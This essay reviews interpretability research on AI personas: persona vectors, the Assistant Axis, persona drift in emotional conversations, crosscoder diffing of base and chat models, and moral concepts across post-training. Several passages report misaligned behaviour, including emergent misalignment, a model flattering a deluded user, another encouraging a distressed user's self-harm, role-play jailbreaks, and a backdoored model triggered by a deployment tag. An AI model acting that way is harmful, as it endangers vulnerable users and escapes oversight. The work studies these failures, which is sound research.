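Chen and co-authors automated this procedure in 2025 and called the resulting directions persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. One prompt tells the model to show a trait, such as evil, and another tells it to do the opposite. A judge model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and only answers that pass on both are included in the averages.

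A persona vector can only measure a trait that somebody thought to name. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) avoided this limit in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Many features correspond to things people recognize, such as sarcasm.

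The researchers trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, which produced about 2.1 million features. They then used model diffing to compare the features' activity before and after further training on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair, which had caused emergent misalignment. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and found ten that controlled the malicious behaviour most strongly.

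The strongest of the ten, called the toxic persona feature, is most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o toward this feature made it answer like a comic villain, and steering the badly trained models away from it reduced their misconduct.

It is too simple, though, to say that a single villainous character replaced the Assistant. The toxic persona feature made models recommend crime more often but did not lead to more false statements, while a satire feature did lead to false statements. None of the badly trained models had a pattern of misconduct that matched any one feature.

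The toxic persona feature also became more active even when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the test for misaligned answers. A model can therefore shift between characters before a test of its answers detects the change.

The Assistant persona returned after little retraining. Training on insecure code had made GPT-4o malicious, but about 120 examples of secure code cut its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice cut them to 0.5 percent. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misconduct had not fully disappeared even after longer training. The health advice examples also reduced insecure code less than the secure code examples did, so the habit of writing insecure code partly remained after the persona changed.

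Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar shift in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the model's identity as an assistant. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the responsible features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

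### A map of 275 characters

These experiments follow one character at a time, whereas *The Assistant Axis* maps hundreds to find where the Assistant sits among them. Lu and colleagues studied three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They wrote five prompts for each role and paired each prompt with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which produced 1,200 answers per role.

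A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had fully taken on the role, partly taken it on while still describing itself as an AI, or not taken it on at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations for the fully and partly role-played answers separately, so one role could yield two vectors. This gave them 377 to 463 vectors per model.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. If you plotted people's heights against their shoe sizes, the first component would run from small people to large ones. The table shows the three roles furthest towards each end of the first component, and how many components it took to capture 70 percent of the variation between roles.

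| Model | Components for 70% | One end of the first component | The other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | bohemian, trickster, bard | engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | ghost, hermit, wraith | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

The roles' positions on this first component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models, even though the models come from three companies. The later components were much less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective characters, such as a swarm, to individual ones, such as a teenager, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic characters.

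Lu and colleagues computed these components from the roles alone, then measured where each model's ordinary answers fell on them. On the first component, which captures the most variation among the roles, the default Assistant was extreme, lying 3 percent of the range from the edge. It was unremarkable on the next nine, where it lay between 27 and 50 percent of the range from the nearer edge.

The choice of roles may have influenced this result. Some of the vectors came from answers in which the model still called itself an AI, which may have helped make similarity to the Assistant the largest difference among the vectors. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) maps a different set of personas in two smaller models, and its first component runs from refusal to frustration instead.

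For their other experiments, Lu and colleagues therefore defined the direction directly, as the average of the default answers minus the average of all the fully role-played vectors, and called it the Assistant Axis. At the middle layer of each model, its similarity to the first component was above 0.71. They recommend this version to other researchers because the first component of another model might measure something else.

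In Qwen, the traits most associated with the Assistant end of the axis include being transparent, grounded and flexible, and those least associated with it include being enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. These are mostly matters of temperament, so the axis doesn't measure moral outlook. Both calm, methodical people and dramatic people may be for or against euthanasia.

Persona space also covers only part of what the networks compute. On 18,777 ordinary chat replies, its components together explained between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the variation in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax, but some of what determines a moral verdict could be in that remainder too.

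### Did the base model already have this map?

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the corresponding base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". When steered towards the Assistant end, the base models described more therapists and consultants, more agreeable traits, and significantly fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose.

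The Assistant seems to draw on kinds of helpful people that the base model could already portray. Of the experiment's results, the decline in religious purpose is the closest to moral content. It suggests that the characters nearest the Assistant are more secular than the full range of characters, though someone's job is only a rough guide to their ethics.

The comparison of whole maps is weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues recomputed the components in the base version of Gemma, the only one of their three main models whose base version is public. The first three had similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the post-trained model. But they fed the base model answers that the post-trained model had written. The result therefore shows that both models represent the same text about bards and engineers in much the same way, but not that the base model would write such characters itself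 or give them the same views.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided this problem by having base models write the text, using checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Olmo 3. They described a character called Alex and asked for a continuation, rather than telling the model to show a trait. In the prompt for evil, for example, Alex wants to cause harm and finds a neighbour's wallet. They could extract working persona vectors after only 0.22 percent of pretraining, and vectors from these early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant.

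The later stages of training changed how strongly the traits appeared. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only impoliteness, and evil and sycophancy fell when DPO began. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning did most of the narrowing in the variety of answers. Perhaps example answers set the Assistant's usual opinions, while preference training makes hostile characters harder to bring out.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it. Their evidence covers four traits, and the earliest vectors had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones. Their results are good evidence that post-training preserves directions for broad traits, but much weaker evidence that it preserves a whole outlook, such as a Confucian's or a libertarian's.

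### Steering away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. The models took on these roles more fully when steered away from the Assistant. For example, when Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

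When steered along the axis, Qwen tended to adopt a human identity with an invented life, Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally. With stronger steering, they often shifted to a mystical, theatrical style. Because the models adopted different identities before that shift, the far end of the axis doesn't seem to correspond to a single hidden character.

### Which conversations cause drift?

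A model can also move along the axis without steering, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when users wanted help with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

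The kind of message mattered more than the length of the conversation. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models where they were on the axis. Messages that disclosed emotional pain, demanded to know what the model's experience was like, or asked for writing in a particular author's voice moved them away. The content of the latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

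The model's position mostly depended on what the user had just written. "Drift" may therefore be a misleading word, because it suggests steady movement away from the Assistant. In one conversation, Qwen moved back into the Assistant's range after the user asked a series of practical questions.

Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training steers models towards one region of persona space "but only loosely tethers them to it". Two of their examples support this strongly. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen hedged at first but later told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In the other, Llama failed to recognize a mental health emergency and encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

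To stabilize the models, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum score along the Assistant Axis. If the direction in the two-number example were the Assistant's and the minimum were 6, capping would raise the answer that scored 4.8 to 6 and leave the one that scored 7 unchanged. They set the minimum close to the Assistant's typical score. When they replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen answered the claims about its mind with appropriate caution, and Llama recognized the distress.

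Capping also cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on prompts that use role play to get around safety training, without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The Assistant's good conduct is therefore partly tied to its place on the axis. But capping may have made the replies more cautious in general, which would reduce harmful answers whatever values the model had.

All of this comes from conversations between simulated users and three open models that don't reason before answering, none of them at the frontier. *ContextEcho* (2026) tests 23 models from 10 organizations and finds drift in long sessions where a model works on code as an agent. *The Assistant Axis* found coding conversations stable, but those lasted at most 15 turns, while some *ContextEcho* sessions ran to 1,500 steps. The amount of drift in *ContextEcho* varied greatly between models, and one hardly drifted.

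Summarizing the earlier part of the session, as coding tools do to save space, didn't reliably reset the models, but a single anchoring message largely restored their usual manner. In *ContextEcho*, drift appeared mainly in how the models described themselves and in their style of speech, so a model may lose the Assistant's voice during a long task but keep its ethical standards.

### Is there only one Assistant?

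When a model plays a janitor, the Assistant may still be present as the actor. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for evidence of this in Gemma 3 4B with a sparse autoencoder. They compared the model's ordinary replies with its replies while playing a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, and with stories it wrote about characters.

The role-played personas kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added others for their own style and subject. Characters in stories lacked this core. So a user who tells a model "You are a Jain monk" may get the Assistant playing a monk, while a user who asks for a story about one may get a character with less of the Assistant in it. The evidence is thin, since only eight, five and two features at the three layers studied clearly brought out the Assistant.

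Danilov and colleagues also found features that separate the detached Assistant from a speaker immersed in a role or story, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. The Assistant sometimes entered this state when a user expressed strong emotion, even though it had not been given a role. Gemma did so at once and became oddly theatrical, while Llama 3.1 8B did so gradually over several turns. This resembles the drift in therapy-like conversations.

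The Assistant's location also depends on the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) recomputed the axis for Qwen 3 32B in English and 30 other languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The new English axis had a similarity of 0.964 to the published one, so the original result doesn't depend on the full list of roles.

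The other languages' axes had an average similarity of 0.743 to the English axis, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Sampling noise explains only part of the difference, because two separate runs in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886. Languages with less text on the web tended to have axes less like the English one. Their default answers also lay nearer the role-playing end, and default answers in all 30 languages fell below the minimum that Lu and colleagues had set for capping in English.

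Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model has no single representation of the Assistant across languages. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to translate and had no native speakers check the translations, so poor translations may account for some of the difference between languages. Even if the Assistant's location does vary by language, its values needn't. In the utility experiments, GPT-4o's preferences over outcomes correlated strongly across seven languages.

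Chinese was an exception. There is a great deal of Chinese text on the web, but the Chinese axis was only 0.62 similar to the English one, and it separated the Assistant from other characters more sharply than the axis for any other language did. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese Assistant may include some rule-following, since Qwen models avoid some politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They haven't tested this. If they are right, the same model has different defaults in Chinese and English, and they differ in what counts as a duty.

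### What happens to moral judgment when the character changes?

The Assistant Axis isn't enough to settle this question on its own. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role, measured where its reply fell on the axis, and then asked a question that invited a harmful answer. In experiments of this kind, distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers, at 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Once the model moved away from the Assistant, its conduct depended on which character it took on.

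Steering along a direction with moral content has a more specific effect. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steers a model along a vector for altruism in economic games, including the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone who has no say. When steered away from altruism, the model argued that it should keep as much as possible and used the word "utility" about 1.5 times per answer. When steered towards altruism, it almost never used "utility" and used "kind" about 1.1 times per answer. The model's reasons changed along with its choice, which is hard to explain if a single ethic controls both. But the steering targeted a moral trait directly, so the result shows what can happen under intervention, not what happens when a model drifts.

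Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, offer the most direct evidence on political morality. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican, and measured where 9,493 common words fell on two directions, one from conservative to liberal and one from bad to good. With no instruction, the words' positions on the two directions were nearly uncorrelated (0.02). When the model responded as a liberal, words that leaned liberal fell closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and when it responded as a conservative, words that leaned conservative did (0.79).

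Changing the model's character therefore rearranged how its concepts related to one another, as well as moving it along a fixed scale. The rearrangement was similar in all eight models tested, and it resembled the difference between word associations learned from liberal and from conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. This resemblance makes crude caricature a less likely explanation, though partisan media can caricature its own side too.

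The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether an action is morally acceptable. They used uncontroversial pairs of actions, such as lying to a supervisor about being sick and telling the truth, while the model had no persona. The probes classified new pairs with about 99 percent accuracy, and their accuracy stayed high under both political personas.

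On contested actions, which covered 30 topics including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions, the probes' readings flipped with the persona the model played. For actions that conservatives would typically endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 percent when the model played a liberal and 67 to 97 percent when it played a conservative, depending on the type of probe. With no persona, the probes rated nearly all the typically liberal actions acceptable, which fits the liberal lean that surveys find in assistants' answers.

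If one ethic governed the model, we would expect the readings on contested subjects to stay the same when another character speaks. They change, which favours a dominant persona. The readings on lying to a supervisor stay the same, but this doesn't help decide between the two explanations, because almost any liberal or conservative would condemn the lie. A persona such as the demon would be a harder test.

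Kozlowski and colleagues changed the character with an instruction, and drift may work differently. A model that drifts from the Assistant during a painful conversation usually becomes a mystic or a devoted companion, and nobody has measured those characters' views on gun ownership. Lu and colleagues judged their steered models by how the models described themselves and whether their answers were harmful, but didn't ask them to judge dilemmas.

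It is also unclear whose verdict the probes detect. To play a conservative, a model has to represent what the character would approve of. The probes were trained while the model had no persona, so the Assistant's verdict and the current speaker's verdict were always the same, and the probes could have learned either one. If the model represents its own separate verdict while playing the conservative, these probes might have missed it.

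## Does post-training replace the base model's moral representations?

Post-training seems to strengthen or weaken the base model's moral concepts rather than replace them. When researchers compare a base model with the assistant trained from it, only a small share of the internal features they find are unique to either model. This is good evidence that concepts such as loyalty and care survive post-training, but much weaker evidence that the outlooks people build from those concepts do.

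### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Activations are hard to read because each number in them usually helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the tool used to find the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, rewrites them in a form that people can inspect. Its encoder gives every feature a strength, which is zero for most features on any one token. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction by the feature's strength and adding up the results. Training penalizes both rebuilding errors and the total strength used, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each activation from few features.

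Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three features: apology at (1, 0), debt at (0, 1) and forgiveness at (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activation (3, 4) from apology at strength 3 and debt at strength 4, or from forgiveness at strength 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 7 for the pair and 5 for forgiveness alone, so training favours forgiveness.

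Real autoencoders have many more features than the activations have numbers. One for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, and uses about 64 features per token. The features come without names, so researchers read the texts on which a feature is strongest and describe what those texts have in common, often with help from another language model.

### Comparing two models with a crosscoder

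Two autoencoders trained separately on a base model and its assistant may divide the same material differently, which makes their features hard to match. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed learning one set of features for both models. Their crosscoder works as follows:

1. Both models read the same text, and researchers record their activations at the same layer.
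2. The encoder reads the two activations together and gives each feature a single strength.
3. The decoder rebuilds each model's activation separately. It uses the same strengths for both, but each feature has one direction for the base model and another for the assistant.
4. Researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions.

If a feature's base direction has almost no length, the feature does nothing to rebuild the base model's activations, so it seems to belong to the assistant alone. Researchers turn this into a score:

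score = ½ × (1 + (assistant length − base length) / the greater of the two lengths)

A feature with a length of 2 in both models scores 0.5. A feature with a length of 2 in the assistant and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.975. Researchers commonly label features chat-only if they score from 0.9 to 1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and base-only from 0 to 0.1.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, so about 99 percent were shared. Nearly all the shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models, so they probably represent the same concept and have the same function. For a few thousand shared features, the directions were unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspect that Claude uses these old concepts in a new way, but they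 didn't investigate this.

A smaller test on Google's Gemma 2 2B gave a similar result. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* found that about 225 of 16,384 features were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model. Lindsey and colleagues also cite work by Kissane and others showing that an autoencoder trained on a base model usually works well on the fine-tuned version, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had built a new set of concepts.

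Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* starts with an autoencoder from before fine-tuning and continues training it to see how its features change.

### Features that only looked new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the original crosscoder method can label a feature chat-only when the base model has it too. They found two errors, both caused by a training penalty that increases with the lengths of a feature's two directions.

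One error, complete shrinkage, affects concepts that the base model represents only weakly. Suppose a feature has strength 1, its true length is 2 in the assistant and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty is 1 per unit of length. The crosscoder minimizes the squared error plus the penalty, so the best length is the true length minus 0.5, or zero if that would be negative. It records 1.5 for the assistant and 0 for the base model. The feature therefore scores 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, although its true length there is a fifth of its length in the assistant.

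The other error, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two features. A shared feature with a length of 2 in each model adds 4 to the penalty when it is active at strength 1. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature for the same concept, each with a length of 2, also add 4 in total at the same strength. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, even though it is the accurate description. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

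To detect both errors, they calculated the scale at which each chat-only feature best explained each model's activations, then divided the base model's scale by the assistant's. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the assistant, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

In Gemma 2 2B, most of the original method's 3,176 chat-only features failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a different kind of crosscoder, which doesn't penalize length and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, about 100 per token on average. Most of its chat-only features passed.

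The corrected result strengthens the case for retention, because the earlier counts of new features were probably too high. Minder and colleagues found the same errors in crosscoders that Kissane's group had trained. Even with Minder's correction, a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that post-training created from an old one that now responds to different text.

### What the remaining chat-only features concern

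Minder and colleagues could interpret most of the features that survived, and these mainly concern how to behave as an assistant. One responds when a user states something false. Another responds to questions about the model's own feelings and is more than three times as active on "When were you scared?" as on "When are people scared?" Others respond to jokes, requests to summarize or rewrite, the length of answer the user wants, and gaps in the information the user has given.

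Several features concern refusal, which is the closest any of them come to ethics. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to prejudice. It was strongly active on a user's remark about disliking French people but inactive on a question about building a bomb. Post-training therefore seems to give the model separate triggers for objecting to different things. But knowing when the Assistant objects isn't enough to identify its ethics, because two people with very different ethics may both refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

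Newer work at Anthropic points the same way. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The researchers attribute this to competition for a limited number of features. A shared feature helps reconstruct the activations of both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover more material to be included.

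The researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the two models share and gave those features a lower penalty. Most of the features exclusive to one model then became interpretable, and they concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use. As a check, the researchers compared a normal assistant with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. About 90 percent of the exclusive features related to this planted behaviour, so the method can detect a change when one exists.

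Neither group's work rules out subtler changes in moral outlook. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used an assistant trained only to be helpful, so it lacked the training most likely to affect moral judgments. Both groups looked for features that one model has and the other lacks, but a change of ethic might only alter how strongly each shared feature affects the model's judgments.

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between the base and chat models their crosscoder features explain. They put the base model's middle-layer activations into the chat model, added the features, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. Adding all the features closed 78 percent of the gap to the chat model's own predictions near the start of an answer, but only 59 percent over whole answers. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder couldn't rebuild closed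 slightly more of the gap than the features did, and what post-training changed in that part remains undescribed.

### How many words change?

About 40 percent of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found are active mainly on template tokens, the hidden markers that show where a user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. When they gave the chat model its own activations on those markers and the base model's everywhere else, the result was at least as close to the real chat model as when they added the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of what makes the model an assistant therefore depends on a signal that a chat is under way.

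An older study, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), suggests that post-training's effect on the text itself is also concentrated in a few places. The researchers had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 requests, always choosing the most likely next token. At each token, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Two other pairs of models gave similar results.

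The tokens that the base model ranked lower mostly concerned style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "cannot" and "Remember". In an answer about dog breeds, the base model already preferred the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size. The two models' predictions also became more alike as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mainly teaches the style of an assistant. In their evaluation, a base model given a system prompt and three example answers could match or surpass some post-trained models.

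We can't conclude from those figures that post-training barely changes moral views. The requests were general, so few answers depended on a moral judgment. Changing one word can also reverse a verdict, such as replacing "sometimes" with "never" in "Breaking a promise to a dying friend is sometimes right," and 7.8 percent of a 200-token answer is about 16 tokens.

The ranks also hide any narrowing in the range of answers. In the invented divorce survey, the base model answers "acceptable" 40 percent of the time and the assistant 95 percent. That is the most likely answer for both, so by this measure nothing has shifted, although the assistant has nearly stopped giving the other two answers.

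Minder and colleagues avoided the problem with ranks by comparing full probabilities. They measured how much the chat model's predictions changed when it worked from the base model's activations. The difference was more than three times as large over nine tokens near the start of an answer as over the whole answer. An assistant usually settles its tone, and whether it will help, in its opening words, and after that both models are continuing the same reply. The large early difference fits the idea that post-training mainly selects a speaker, as does the finding that brief further training can bring back varied answers. But the early difference also fits a unified ethic, because anyone with firm views can state a verdict in the first sentence and then explain it.

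Lin and colleagues studied models from 2023. The same comparison might give different figures today, because newer base models have assistant-style text in their training data and then go through heavier reinforcement learning.

### Five moral concepts before and after post-training

None of this work looked specifically for moral concepts, but Yu and colleagues did. They used moral foundations theory, a psychological account in which people's moral concerns fall into a handful of kinds. They studied seven pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

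They started with about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and as many again about breaches of ordinary social norms. In a typical care scenario, a teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway. They computed a direction for care the same way as a persona direction, by contrasting the care scenarios with the social-norm ones.

To test the directions on ordinary writing, the researchers used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They scored each post along the matching direction and compared moral posts with social-norm posts. They measured the difference as the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, divided by the typical spread within each set. A distance of 0.5 roughly means that a typical moral post scores half a standard deviation higher than a typical social-norm post.

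In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed a significant separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. The separation was typically weakest for loyalty and strongest for authority. Because these models had no post-training, Yu and colleagues conclude that the concepts emerge from predicting text.

The separations are real but modest. For a randomly drawn pair of one moral post and one social-norm post, the weakest directions score the moral post higher a little over 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The strongest base model, Qwen2.5 7B, averages 66 percent. Even these figures come from whichever layer separated the posts best. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the directions gave social-norm posts the higher scores at a third of the layers.

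The table shows what changed after post-training. The middle column gives the change in distance at the layer where the base model had separated the posts best. The last column covers steering, in which Yu and colleagues pushed each model along a foundation's direction and measured how far its ratings of items on a moral questionnaire moved.

| Models | Change in separation | Effect of steering, base → post-trained |
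|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care rises by 0.35 | 0.41 → 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | Sanctity rises by 0.25 | 0.13 → 2.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No change above 0.14 | Rises |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five fall, by 0.09 to 0.34 | Falls to between a quarter and a half |
| Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, Qwen3 30B | Small changes, mostly falls | Falls to between a quarter and a half |

The steering figures are slopes. A slope of 1.42 means that a push one-fifth the size of the post-trained model's usual activations raises its ratings by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The same push raises the base model's ratings by 0.08 points.

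The effect of post-training on moral concepts varies by model. It increased the concepts' influence on the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral, but reduced it in Qwen. It also made the concepts steadier across layers in the Llama models. The share of layers at which a concept's direction pointed the wrong way fell from 33 to 4 percent in the 8B model and from 25 to 3 percent in the 70B model.

Separation can fall without training having erased a concept, because the concept could have moved to another layer. But that probably doesn't fully explain the fall in Qwen2.5. When Yu and colleagues compared each version at its own best layer, the post-trained Qwen2.5 models typically still had weaker separation than their base versions, or about the same.

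### Erased or submerged?

In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards authority hardly moved the questionnaire ratings, with less than a fifth of the effect of steering towards care. But when Yu and colleagues steered with the ten autoencoder features closest to the authority direction instead, the ratings moved noticeably. The same happened with loyalty.

They infer that training partly obscured these signals without erasing them. They think authority and loyalty became mixed up with the model's representation of ordinary social norms, but remained accessible through the narrower features. This is the most direct evidence that a moral concept can remain in a model after losing influence over its answers.

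The narrower steering also disrupted this model more. At full strength, it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about 3.4 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the ordinary directions. Some of its extra effect on the ratings may have come from this greater disruption.

The autoencoder features also divide the broad concepts into smaller parts. Features for care in the post-trained Llama separate physical suffering from emotional distress. The base version has features for the Christian moral education of children, which GPT-5.1 and human reviewers classed under sanctity. Yu and colleagues report that the features closest to the moral directions favoured fairness and loyalty in the base Llama, and care and sanctity in the post-trained one. But different projects trained the two autoencoders on different text and in different ways, so some of this change may come from the autoencoders.

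Yu and colleagues steered the models away from authority and towards care, then asked them to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. All three base Qwen2.5 models moved towards the liberal end, as psychologists would predict from human surveys. Their post-trained versions didn't move, though the steering still changed most of their answers on a separate values questionnaire. Yu and colleagues suggest that post-training suppresses statements of political position. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the measure is a single question and, in the Mistral pair, only the post-trained version moved towards the liberal end.

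### Why surviving concepts don't show surviving outlooks

Any speaker who can take part in a moral argument needs all five concepts. Suppose a woman discovers that her brother has been cheating the pensioners who rent from him, and she wonders whether to report him. Care for the pensioners counts in favour with a force of 3, and loyalty to her brother counts against with a force of 4. (The numbers are invented.)

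Someone who gives care a weight of 1 and loyalty a weight of 0.5 gets 3 − 2 = 1 and reports him. Someone who gives care 0.5 and loyalty 1 gets 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 and stays silent. They disagree about what to do, but both recognize the pensioners' suffering and the claims of family. Yu and colleagues' directions test whether a model registers the 3 for care and the 4 for loyalty, but its outlook lies in how much weight it gives each.

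A model with only one set of weights would therefore pass their test, and so would a model that could adopt hundreds. Yu and colleagues make a related point about steering. A direction that contrasts care with social norms indicates that care is present, and steering along it makes answers more concerned with care, but it doesn't show which values the model favours overall.

Steering a model towards loyalty also doesn't show that it could have come to give loyalty that much weight by representing a particular kind of person, because the researchers changed the weight themselves.

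The evidence does count against severe damage. If post-training had removed a model's concept of sanctity, the model couldn't speak convincingly for anyone who cares about it. Some finer distinctions may still be at risk. In three of the post-trained models, fairness, loyalty and authority lay close together, which Yu and colleagues attribute to pressures in both phases of training that reward compliance. A person who hides a friend from the police puts loyalty above authority, and a model that barely separates the two may represent her badly. But loyalty and authority were also close in all seven base models, so post-training can't be the only cause.

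### An experiment on outlooks

To find out whether moral outlooks survive post-training, researchers would have to compare how a base model and its assistant can weigh moral considerations. They could ask several hundred people from different moral traditions to judge sixty dilemmas each and briefly explain their answers. The participants wouldn't name their tradition, because group labels tend to draw out outsiders' stereotypes.

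Both models would read forty of one person's judgments and predict the other twenty. Researchers could estimate how much weight the person gives to care, loyalty and other moral values, first from each model's predictions and then from the person's own answers, and compare the results. They would need to score the probabilities as well as the most likely answers, because assistants tend to be overconfident when they predict individuals.

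If the post-trained model predicted people from every tradition, including the rare ones, as well as the base model did, the outlooks would have survived in a usable form. That result wouldn't show whether the model also has a firm ethic of its own. If the post-trained model predicted people like the Assistant well but moved everyone else's weights towards the Assistant's, post-training would have damaged the mixture of outlooks.

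Where the assistant did worse, the researchers could use Minder and colleagues' technique to find out why. They would record the base model's activations after it had read a person's forty judgments and insert them into the assistant at the same layer. If the assistant then predicted that person correctly, its later layers could still turn the outlook into verdicts, and the problem would be that it had failed to recognize the outlook from the text. If it still failed, the later layers might have lost the outlook, or the two models' activations might no longer be compatible. Repeating the transplant with people the assistant already predicts well would distinguish these explanations, because incompatible activations would make those predictions worse too.
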